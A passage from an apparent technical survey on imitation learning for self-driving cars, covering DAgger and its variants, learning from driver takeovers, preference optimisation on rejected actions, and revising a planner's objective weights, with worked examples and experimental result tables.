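This argument applies to any policy with a low error in the situations it reaches, and DAgger is a way to find one. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In each round the algorithm chooses a policy and is then scored on that policy's error in the situations it reaches. If the algorithm always picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, its average error comes close to $\varepsilon_N$, the error that the best single policy in the class would have had on the same $N$ sets of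 situations. At least one policy in the sequence must then have an error about that low in the situations it reaches, so its cost is at most $J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, once the number of rounds is large enough relative to $uT$. The guarantee is for the best policy in the sequence, and the last one may be worse.

The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear controllers trained with a regularised squared error meet this condition, but neural networks don't. The guarantee therefore gives a reason to expect that labels help current driving systems, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

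Because steering is continuous, the bound also needs a different measure of error. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) replaced the chance of disagreement with the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and $u$ with the most that the total cost can rise per unit of change in one action. They also derived a bound of the same form for cloning, but its constant depends on how well the learner recovers from an error, rather than how well the expert does. In the worst case, the constant for cloning is as large as the number of steps left in the drive.

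### A drift and a late brake

How much labels can help therefore depends on $u$. In this example, each step outside the lane has a cost of 1. A car 30 centimetres off its line can take one wrong action without leaving the lane, because the expert steers it back, so the mistake adds no cost. At 80 centimetres, one wrong action may push the car over the marking, and the expert may need ten steps (one second) to bring it back. So $u$ is about 10 for lane keeping, and the bound for the minute is 6, a sixtieth of the worst case for cloning.

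Now suppose the car is 15 metres behind a stationary lorry, still travelling at 15 metres a second. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in 14.1 metres. If the policy delays braking by one step of 0.1 seconds, only 13.5 metres remain, and the car hits the lorry at 3 metres a second even if the expert then brakes fully. If each step after the crash adds a penalty of 1, $u$ is close to $T$, and the bound is no better than the bound for cloning.

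The bound is too pessimistic for this lorry because $u$ is the maximum over all situations, and in most of them a mistake does less harm. A driver who sees the lorry from 40 metres away makes about sixteen decisions before the last one at which braking still prevents a crash. Failing to brake at any of the sixteen does no harm if the expert brakes at the next step. The expert labels all of them, and a retrained policy needs to brake in time at only one. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, there are no earlier decisions to label. The labels after that moment are all "brake fully", which is correct and reduces the speed of the impact but doesn't teach the policy how to avoid it. For such cases the policy needs examples in which the expert was already driving slowly past the van.

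*RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies DAgger to SimLingo, a pre-trained driving policy, in the CARLA simulator, and uses the expert program only where it estimates that the car can still recover. It also widens the range of paths and speeds the expert can choose from, and simulates the chosen manoeuvre before accepting it as training data. This improved closed-loop performance on several benchmarks. The estimate assumes that nearby cars won't react for a short time, so it can be wrong if one does. The expert's set of manoeuvres may also leave out some that would have worked.

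### When the learner's situations are the wrong ones to learn from

The bound can also be uninformative when $u$ is small, because $\varepsilon_N$ may be large. If a poor policy spends its drives in difficult places, the best fit to the labels from those places may be a poor driver too. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a race in which the road splits into a paved branch and a muddy one. A policy that takes the muddy branch and then drives it exactly as the expert would makes only one wrong decision, so its error is low, but it will lose the race.

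They also prove that DAgger can get stuck. In a driving version of their construction, the learner can choose between only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert turns left at the first fork and keeps left from then on, but occasionally the car ends up on the right-hand road by chance, and there the expert keeps right. If most of the first few demonstrations happened to go right, the first policy is "always right". Each of its drives then adds one "left" label at the fork and two "right" labels afterwards, so "right" stays in the majority and the policy never changes, even with unlimited data. More demonstrations from the expert would have corrected the mistake. The chance of such a start falls exponentially with the number of initial demonstrations, so the problem mainly matters when there are very few of them.

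The trap depends on a policy class too simple to go left at the fork and right later. In the same study, Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on 100 random mazes, using a program as the expert. With a linear classifier as the policy, DAgger did clearly better than cloning, though neither matched the expert. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. This agrees with the easy regime that Spencer and colleagues describe. It remains unclear whether a large neural network in a real car is more like the trees or the linear classifier.

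### Super Tux Kart: twenty laps of labels

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on driving in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The policy steered a kart at fixed speed on Star Track, a course that floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. Five times a second, it computed a steering value as a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image. The expert was a person using an analogue joystick. The experiment ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labelled images per round and $\beta=0$ after the first.

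Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared DAgger with plain behavioural cloning trained on the same amount of data, and with SMILe, an earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell. SMILe also trains a new policy each round, but it keeps all of them and chooses among them at random while driving.

| Method | Falls per lap |
|---|---|
| Cloning | No improvement as expert laps accumulated |
| SMILe | About 2 after 20 rounds |
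| DAgger | Almost none after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

Extra expert laps didn't help cloning because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Ross and colleagues attribute SMILe's remaining falls partly to its random choice among policies, some of which were bad.

The kart-racing experiment suited DAgger. A linear policy on a tiny image couldn't reproduce a human's driving, so cloning was at its weakest, and the loss was convex, so the theory applied. Mistakes did little harm, since the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. Because the policies trained and raced on the same track, the result is evidence about recovery from drift, but not much evidence about driving on unfamiliar roads.

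### AutoRally: labels on a real vehicle

Pan and colleagues ran the comparison on a physical one-fifth-scale AutoRally car weighing 22 kilograms. It drove around an oval dirt track about 3 metres wide and 30 metres long, at a target speed of 7.5 metres a second. The expert was a program that planned two seconds ahead using satellite positioning and motion sensors worth more than 6,000 dollars. The learner, a neural network with about ten million parameters, had one camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost under 500 dollars. It set steering and throttle 50 times a second, so a one-minute run had a horizon of 3,000 steps.

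The team cloned the expert on 3,000 pairs and then ran three rounds of DAgger from that policy, one drive per round. The expert had a 60 per cent chance of controlling each step in the first round, 36 per cent in the second and about 21 per cent in the third. For comparison, they trained cloned policies on equal amounts of data from the expert's own driving. Each policy then drove three test runs without the expert, and the results below are averages.

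| Training pairs | Cloning: share of run completed | Cloning: average speed | DAgger: share of run completed | DAgger: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | – | – |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 6.02 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 100% | 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 100% | 6.07 m/s |

The expert averaged 6.05 metres a second. The cloned policy trained on the least data finished its runs because it had learned the throttle badly and drove slowly. Clones trained on more data reached the expert's speed and crashed, in one example into a stretch of the boundary that the expert had rarely approached. The DAgger policies sometimes strayed there too, but recovered. In their own test runs, the DAgger policies' steering and throttle errors fell with every round, from 0.090 to 0.064, while the clones' errors stayed between 0.105 and 0.123.

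This is stronger evidence than results from a video game, and it shows that a network's ten million parameters don't by themselves make up for a lack of recoveries in the training data. The test was still small, with three runs per policy on one track with no other traffic. The comparison also favours DAgger because the team used no shifted or side-camera images, which had been a standard remedy for drift since Pomerleau's work. It is unknown how much of the gap those images would have closed. The team also stopped every run that was about to crash and left it out of the data, so even here the labels came from the less dangerous part of what the policy would have done.

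### SafeDAgger: labels only where the policy is likely to fail

DAgger requires an expert to label every step of every drive, and most steps are uneventful. In 2026, Gao and colleagues still describe dependence on dense expert annotation as a central challenge for this line of work. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) proposed SafeDAgger, which adds a second, smaller network that predicts where the policy will disagree with the expert.

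The safety network reads an inner layer of the driving network and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". It trains on situations with a recorded expert action. A situation counts as unsafe if the driving network's steering value differs from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the initial cloning, 77.7 per cent of the training examples were safe. During data collection, the driving network drives when the safety network outputs "safe", and the expert drives otherwise. Only the unsafe situations are added to the dataset, with the expert's labels, and then both networks are retrained.

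Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using a program as the expert. They added lane markings to the tracks and put 40 other cars on each of the seven training tracks. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images. Ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 images a round and trained on a random selection as large as SafeDAgger's. On three unfamiliar tracks, the SafeDAgger policy drove perfectly after the third round, while ordinary DAgger improved much more slowly. Both trained on the same number of images, so the gain came from the choice of images. Cloning on more data from the expert did not produce a good driver.

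The safety network also helped during the tests. The policy trained only by cloning drove perfectly if the expert program took over whenever the network's output was "unsafe", which happened 7.11 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 per cent in traffic. That share fell over successive rounds of SafeDAgger.

SafeDAgger measures disagreement, which is a poor proxy for danger. A steering difference of 0.05 is harmless on a wide, empty straight but may be serious beside a parked van, and the criterion ignores the brake. In terms of the bound, SafeDAgger reduces $\varepsilon$ where it is large but does not account for $u$. The solvability test in *RoG-DAgger* comes closer to measuring $u$.

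A similar selection can save human supervisors time. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), a study of robot hands, supervisors decided where to step in by reviewing only two-second clips in which the policy was uncertain. Collecting a correction took about 40 per cent less time than when they watched whole runs.

### Labels from people who are not in control

In the AutoRally and TORCS experiments, a program provided the labels. Labelling is harder for people, because in DAgger the labeller often turns a wheel that doesn't control the car.

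In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to train a small drone to fly between trees. While the policy steered, a pilot watched the camera image and moved a joystick to show the correct turn. Pilots could easily choose left or right, but because they couldn't see the drone respond to the joystick, they often turned too hard, and a policy that copied those labels quickly became worse. For the lane-keeping car, the right label for a small drift might be one degree, but a driver who turns the wheel that far and sees nothing happen will turn it further, perhaps to three degrees, and the retrained car will swing across the lane.

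The pilots' labels were also late. Suppose a driver needs half a second to respond when the car suddenly veers. At ten pairs a second, the first five pairs are still labelled "straight on", so the network trains on the wrong response when the right one matters most. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 7.5 metres in that half second.

The drone team made three changes. They drew a line on the pilot's screen showing roughly where the current joystick position would take the drone. They replayed the flight at a third of its speed for labelling, which would cut the half-second delay to about a sixth of a second of real motion. They also let pilots take over or force a landing before a crash. With these changes, DAgger worked. Indoors, the cloned drone hit obstacles, but after three rounds the pilot no longer had to step in on any of the 11 training layouts. In dense forest, the drone flew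 about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the human pilot, and many of its failures involved trees outside the camera's view. Performance in the forest dipped after the second round before it improved, which is a good reason to keep and test every policy.

Replay doesn't solve the problem completely. Laskey and colleagues asked ten students to train a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's runs over two DAgger rounds. To label a run, they watched it on video at half speed and marked the right movement with a mouse. The policies trained with labels succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those trained on demonstrations alone. Five of the students later tried to label their own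 demonstrations with the movements they had just made. The correlation between label and movement was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

A study of ten students on one table-top task can't settle the matter for cars, but the size of the inconsistency is still striking because the students disagreed with themselves. Random errors like these matter less than systematic ones. In the mazes, Laskey and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the labels with random actions, and DAgger and cloning both still reached the expert's level but needed more data. Turning too hard and reacting late are systematic errors, so more labels of the same kind would reinforce them.

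When $\beta$ is above zero, DAgger gives control to the driver at some steps and to the policy at others. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that the driver then feels a lag in the steering and compensates by turning more, much as pilots can cause oscillations by overcorrecting an aircraft. In their simulated test, a car had to weave between vehicles parked about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. All methods began with a policy cloned on 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Under DAgger, the driver's share of control fell from 85 per cent to about 44, and the policy's rates of collision and road departure became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels got worse as the driver lost control, which fits the timing, but they did not measure label quality.

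A program used as the expert avoids both faults because it doesn't need to feel the car respond. However, it may base its labels on things the learner can't observe, such as the pedestrian behind the van. *RoG-DAgger* therefore restricts the expert to the learner's field of view. A better policy can also do the labelling. In *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), a study of robots, policies trained on human corrections relabel recordings of earlier runs with new target actions, though their remaining errors can then enter the data as labels. Kelly and colleagues keep the human expert but collect labels only during takeovers.

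## What can a car learn from a driver's takeover?

A driver who takes over feels the car respond, so the recording shows how the driver actually steers. DAgger collects a label for every step, but a driver who takes over for four seconds of a one-minute drive labels only 40 of 600 steps. Methods for learning from takeovers differ mainly in how they treat the other 560.

### The parts of a takeover

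Suppose a car trained by behavioural cloning drives along a street at 10 metres a second while a driver watches. The driver does nothing for 20 seconds. Then the car approaches a parked van and moves out too late, on a path that would clear the van by half a metre. The driver grabs the wheel, steers out to leave 1.1 metres, returns to the lane and lets go four seconds after taking over.

The 20 seconds that the driver tolerated are weak evidence that the car was driving acceptably. They don't show that the driver would have driven the same way, because the car may have been a little nearer the kerb than the driver likes, or the driver may have been distracted. The last second or so before the takeover is evidence that the car was driving badly, since it was already on the wrong path before the driver reacted.

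A takeover shows that, at that moment, the driver expected letting the car continue to be worse than the trouble of stepping in. It also provides both the driver's action and the one the policy was about to carry out in the same situation.

The recovery yields 40 examples of what an expert does in situations that the demonstrations rarely include. They are good evidence of how to recover but poorer evidence of how to drive, because a driver who had been steering all along would have moved out earlier and more gently.

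A driver who hands back control presumably trusts the car to carry on from that situation. Most methods use this moment only to stop recording, although it provides an example from the safe side of the boundary that the car crossed when the driver took over.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) separates takeovers that the situation demands from those that drivers make by choice, such as pressing the accelerator because the car slows down too early for a lower speed limit. In an earlier road study of the same speed controller, drivers gave their reasons for each takeover, and most had simply wanted a different speed. Such a takeover is evidence of one driver's preference, and another driver might not have intervened.

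### Imitating the recovery

Human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2018 and published at a robotics conference the following year, learns from the recovery alone. Ordinary DAgger decides at random who controls each step. Here the driver decides, so the car follows

$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\hat\pi_i(o_t),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human driver, $\hat\pi_i$ is the current policy, and $g$ is 1 while the driver has control and 0 otherwise. The driver responds to the full situation $x_t$, and the policy only to $o_t$, the part of it that its sensors pick up. After each round the dataset grows by the recoveries:

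$$\mathcal{D}\leftarrow\mathcal{D}\cup\{(o_t,\pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t)=1\}.$$

Training then proceeds as in ordinary DAgger. In the van example, the method keeps the 40 pairs from the recovery and discards the 200 steps before it.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on the same task of weaving between parked cars, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers (the car's position, heading and speed, its distance from each edge of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane) and set the steering angle and speed. After initial cloning on 10,000 labels, each method added roughly 2,000 labels per round for five rounds. Cloning used more of the expert's own driving, DAgger used shared control, and human-gated DAgger used recoveries. The last round of human-gated DAgger was smaller because the driver by then had too few reasons to step in.

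In simulation, Kelly and colleagues measured collisions and road departures per metre on the same eight obstacle layouts after every round. Human-gated DAgger improved faster and more steadily than the other two methods on both measures.

They then repeated the experiment on a real car, with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat at the controls, and a second person, who could see the simulated road, drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals. The second person took control from the policy by turning that wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The table covers the first 5,000 samples, or roughly a kilometre, of each policy's test driving. Its last column gives the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how much the distributions of the policy's and the human's steering angles differ and is zero if they are identical.

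| Method | Collisions | Collisions per km | Road departures | Departures per km | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 5.84 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.1057 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

One collision against none is no evidence of a difference, but six departures against none is better evidence. If the cloned and human-gated policies were equally likely to leave the road and the departures were independent, the chance of all six coming from the cloned policy would be 1 in 64. The 21 per cent difference in steering between human-gated and ordinary DAgger is more informative than the single departure, but it too comes from five obstacle layouts. Kelly and colleagues treat the road results only as a reason for further tests.

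They also learned from when the driver took over. Their policy was a group of networks trained on the same task, and the spread of the networks' outputs served as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, they then started the finished policy in situations on either side of the threshold, drawn from the same range of positions, headings and speeds. Above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre and left the road about 20 times as often. The driver's choice of when to step in therefore helped to locate the situations where the policy was unreliable, although the driver never saw the doubt values.

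Imitating the recovery doesn't teach the car to avoid the trouble in the first place. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a small counterexample. In an equivalent case on the road, a car can choose between a clear left-hand lane and a right-hand lane with a van in it, and the original demonstrations don't cover the choice. The car picks the right-hand lane every time, and every time the driver takes over and steers round the van, so the dataset fills up with examples of steering round the van. A policy that keeps choosing the right-hand lane and copies the rescue perfectly has an imitation error of zero, so training doesn't push it towards the left-hand lane.

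### Treating non-intervention as mild approval

Expert Intervention Learning uses the steps that human-gated DAgger discards. It assumes that the driver finds a certain set of situations and actions good enough, lets the car drive while it stays within this set, and takes over as soon as it leaves. Under this assumption, the steps without a takeover also show which situations and actions the driver finds good enough.

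The method learns a function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the car always takes the action with the lowest cost. Unlike the value functions of reinforcement learning, $Q_\theta$ doesn't predict a total of future rewards. It only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint, where $B$ is a fixed threshold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a)&\le B &&\text{for driving that the driver tolerated,}\\
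Q_\theta(s,a)&> B &&\text{for the last steps before the takeover,}\\
Q_\theta(s,a)&< Q_\theta(s,a')\ \text{ for all } a'\neq a &&\text{for the driver's actions in the recovery.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the recovery constraint requires the policy to copy anyone. During tolerated driving, any action with a cost below $B$ is fine, even if the driver would have chosen another. Training turns each constraint into a penalty for the amount by which $Q_\theta$ violates it:

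$$\ell=\max(0,\,Q_\theta-B),\qquad \ell=\max(0,\,B-Q_\theta),\qquad \ell=\sum_{a'}\max\big(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')\big).$$

Suppose that $B=0$ and the car's action ten seconds before the takeover has a cost of 0.3. The driver tolerated it, so the penalty is 0.3 and training lowers the cost. Half a second before the takeover, holding the lane behind the van has a cost of −0.4. That step counts as bad, so the penalty is 0.4 and training raises the cost. In the recovery, the driver's steering to the left has a cost of −0.2 and going straight on has a cost of −0.5. The penalty is therefore 0.3, and some penalty remains until steering left has the lower cost. The car in the two-lane example now has a reason to change lanes, because training raises the cost of the steps that lead up to each takeover.

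Spencer and colleagues proved that the best policy in the sequence comes close to the lowest total penalty that any fixed parameters could have achieved over all the rounds. The proof assumes convex losses, as DAgger's does. They also showed that a similar guarantee holds when the driver only presses a stop button, since the button still separates good driving from bad. Human-gated DAgger's guarantee covers only how closely the policy imitates the driver's recoveries.

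They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner. The car had to take a sharp right turn indoors without touching the walls, choosing among 64 short manoeuvres at each step. Its cost function was a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, such as curvature and the distance to the nearest obstacle. They labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad because the controller looked 15 steps ahead and would have been evaluating the faulty manoeuvre for that long. Every method began with the same very poor parameters and one full demonstration, and trained for 24 rounds of at most 70 steps.

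| Method | Expert steps until collision-free | Total steps until collision-free | Jerkiness of steering after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Not reached in 1,680 | Not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The 311 steps amount to about a minute of human control. Human-gated DAgger needed even fewer, so this test doesn't support the idea that learning from the times when the driver doesn't intervene makes a car safe sooner. Learning from those times did make the car drive better. A policy trained mostly on recoveries weaved with jerky steering, as if it were always recovering, whereas the other policy had also learned that its own smooth driving was acceptable. In simulation, where a program played the expert, Expert Intervention Learning did better on both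 counts of steps.

The researchers also used the simulation to vary how readily the expert stepped in. A very strict expert took over so early that the car seldom reached the situations it needed to learn about, so the expert had to supply more labels. A very lenient one gave the car almost nothing to learn from. An expert between these extremes worked best.

### Preferring the driver's action to the policy's own

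When a driver takes over, they reject the driving policy's action and carry out another. Preference optimisation trains the policy on both actions. Each training example contains the situation $s$, the driver's action $a^+$ and the policy's rejected action $a^-$, and the loss falls as $a^+$ becomes more probable relative to $a^-$.

The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models:

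$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference counts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the one from before preference training. The loss depends on how far the two probabilities have moved from their starting values. Nobody has to write a reward function, which suits takeovers because a driver who grabs the wheel doesn't give the car a numerical score.

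SimPO, a simpler variant, needs no reference policy. It compares the two probabilities directly and requires the preferred action to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|a^+|}\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\frac{\beta}{|a^-|}\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)-\gamma\right)$$

The lengths $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of symbols in a language model's answers. Both are 1 when the policy picks a whole path from a fixed list, as in the *TakeAD* system (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on takeovers by an expert program.

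Training a policy to clone the driver's recovery may not teach it to reject its own mistake. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to its own path past the van, 0.1 to the driver's path, and 0.3 to all other paths combined. The cloning loss depends only on the probability of the driver's path. If training raises that probability to 0.3 by taking 0.2 from the other paths, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the car still takes its own path because 0.6 is still the highest probability. The preference loss pushes the policy's own path down as hard as it pushes the driver's path up.

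Liu and colleagues add a constant to the loss so that the loss reaches zero once the driver's path is the most probable. With their settings of $\beta=\gamma=0.1$, the van example starts with a loss of about 0.1, and training on it stops as soon as the driver's path becomes more probable than the policy's. On Bench2Drive, further imitation alone raised the driving score from 61.82 to 63.64, preference training alone raised it to 63.44, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to 65.85. These differences are small for this benchmark, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that preference training has little effect until imitation has made the driver's path fairly probable.

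### Carrying the preference forward

A takeover corrects the car in one situation, but without it the car would have gone on to worse ones. Those are never recorded, because an attentive driver steps in before the car reaches them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predicted situations in their place.

Their system computes where the car would be over the next ten steps, one second in all, if it kept repeating its current action, and shows the driver this path as a row of dots on the screen. If the driver takes over in situation $s$, the system takes the first $L$ predicted situations $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_L$ and stores the triple $(\tilde s_i,a_h,a_n)$ for each, where $a_h$ is the driver's action in $s$ and $a_n$ is the policy's. Training minimises the sum of a preference loss on these triples and a cloning loss on the driver's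 recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid\tilde s_i)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid\tilde s_i)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s)\big]$$

In the van example, the driver steers four degrees left where the policy would have gone straight. With $L=4$, the system also records that steering left is better than going straight at points one, two, three and four metres closer to the van, where the car never went. With $L=30$, it would record the same preference 30 metres further on, where the van may be well behind and the car should be back in its lane.

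Cai and colleagues prove a bound that contains this trade-off. The gap between driver and policy is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error that remains after training, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the copied preferences differ from what the driver would really have done in the predicted situations, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far those situations differ from the ones that the policy reaches. A longer $L$ reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ and increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. In their driving tests, success rose until $L=4$ and then declined.

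The tests took place in heavy traffic in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, while human drivers supervised through a game controller. Each interactive method had 10,000 steps of training in total. The policies then drove alone on unfamiliar roads.

| Method | Steps under human control | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (imitates the takeover data) | 5,200 | 23% |
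| Proxy Value Propagation (learns a value function that discourages takeovers) | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

At ten steps a second, 2,900 steps are less than five minutes of driving. Expert Intervention Learning's result was only 1 per cent, although it had done well on the small car. That car chose among 64 manoeuvres using a few features its designers knew to be relevant, whereas the MetaDrive policy turned 259 numbers into continuous steering and acceleration. Mild approval may give too little information to train a policy of that kind, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

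Further tests removed or replaced parts of the method, with a trained network in place of the human driver. The full method completed 81 per cent of trips, compared with 42 per cent without the preference loss and 4 per cent without the cloning loss. Cloning the driver's action in the predicted situations, without comparing it with a rejected action, gave 36 per cent, which was worse than not using those situations at all. Predicting them with a simple model of the car's motion, which treated all other traffic as stationary, gave 78 per cent, nearly as good as running the simulator forward. Replacing the preference loss with DPO made almost no difference (80 per cent), but DPO needed a reference policy cloned from 10,000 expert steps.

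All of this happened in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the driver always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

### Revising the car's objective

Many cars choose a path by scoring candidates. The score is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\Phi(\text{path})$, where $\Phi$ lists features such as clearance and smoothness and $\theta$ holds their weights. In such a car, a takeover can change the weights:

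$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\text{corrected path})-\Phi(\text{planned path})\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. A feature gains weight if the driver increased it and loses weight if the driver reduced it.

Take the path past the van, with two features: clearance in metres, and smoothness, measured as minus the highest sideways acceleration in metres per second squared. The planned path has features (0.5, −0.6), and the driver's has (1.1, −1.0), since it leaves more room but swerves harder. The weights start at (0.5, 1.0). With $\alpha=0.5$, the update is

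$$\theta=(0.5,\ 1.0)+0.5\cdot(0.6,\ -0.4)=(0.8,\ 0.8).$$

| Path | Clearance | Smoothness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Corrected | 1.1 | −1.0 | −0.45 | 0.08 |

The car now ranks the driver's path above its own. Without further examples, it will also leave more room beside the next van, and beside a cyclist if the clearance feature covers cyclists. Training on a recorded recovery does not guarantee this kind of generalization.

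The rule follows from a simple loss. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) writes it as

$$\ell(\theta)=1+\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\text{planned})-\Phi(\text{corrected})\big).$$

The planner picks the candidate path with the highest score, so the loss is at least 1 whenever the driver overrules it. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $\Phi(\text{planned})-\Phi(\text{corrected})$, so a gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\,(\Phi(\text{corrected})-\Phi(\text{planned}))$ to $\theta$.

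In an earlier version of this idea, *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013), a robot arm learned how to move groceries across a checkout counter, for example by keeping a knife away from people. Users could correct the arm by shifting one point of its planned path to a somewhat better place, without showing it the best movement, and its choices still approached their hidden preferences over time. This is an advantage for learning from takeovers, because a driver who has half a second to react will rarely produce an ideal path.

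The update can't distinguish what the driver wanted from what the emergency forced them to do. In the same example, the weight on smoothness fell from 1.0 to 0.8, although the driver probably likes smooth driving and swerved only because the car had left the manoeuvre so late.

The driver may also have swung out for a reason that isn't on the list of features, such as a child standing behind the van. The update still attributes the correction to clearance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, reduce this error by multiplying the step by the estimated probability that the features explain the correction. Their rule has a minus sign because their weights apply to costs. If the probability is 0.2, the weights in the van example move only to (0.56, 0.96).

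The method estimates the probability that a correction concerns one of the robot's features by comparing the person's push on the arm with the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. A person who wants a cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so a push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only slightly was probably about something else. When people twisted the arm to keep a cup upright, which the robot had no feature for, the ordinary rule changed the weight on height above the table and the arm began to oscillate. The damped rule left that weight almost unchanged. A steering wheel provides less information than an arm that people can push in any direction, and the method has not been tested on a car.

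Hu, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning*, apply the idea to automated lane changes. Their system first learns from past takeovers which positions relative to the surrounding cars tend to make drivers take over. It then computes a path that balances the old objective against staying in the middle of the remaining zone, and adjusts the weights towards that path rather than the driver's recorded one. In simulation, it needed 13.8 takeovers on average (between 6 and 26) before a driver no longer had reason to take over. The simulated drivers had fixed preferences for following distance and lane-change time, so they were far more consistent than people are.

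### What each method assumes about the driver

| Method | What has to be true of the driver |
|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | The driver spots trouble in time, and the recovery is worth copying as it stands |
| Expert Intervention Learning | The driver watches all the time and steps in at the same level of badness |
| DPO and SimPO | The driver's action is better than the policy's at that moment, though not necessarily the best |
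| Predictive Preference Learning | The driver's action would still be better a few steps later |
| Objective revision | The driver improves the path for reasons that the car's features can express |

The preference methods assume the least about any single action, while Expert Intervention Learning depends the most on the driver's attention. Spencer and colleagues tested what happens when Expert Intervention Learning's assumption fails, using a racing game and an expert network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. Expert Intervention Learning and human-gated DAgger both improved quickly at first, then plateaued at a level determined by the expert's inconsistency.

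All five methods also assume that drivers want the car to drive the way they do. The evidence is mixed. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which people preferred an automated style like their own, and two in which everyone preferred a more defensive one.

Their own system therefore mixes the driver's behaviour with the car's. It controls only speed, using a map of the route, and it assumes that drivers react late and too strongly. If a driver presses the accelerator between the points $d_0$ and $d_n$ on the road, the system stretches the recorded speeds backwards,

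$$d_i'=d_i-0.5\,(d_n-d_i),$$

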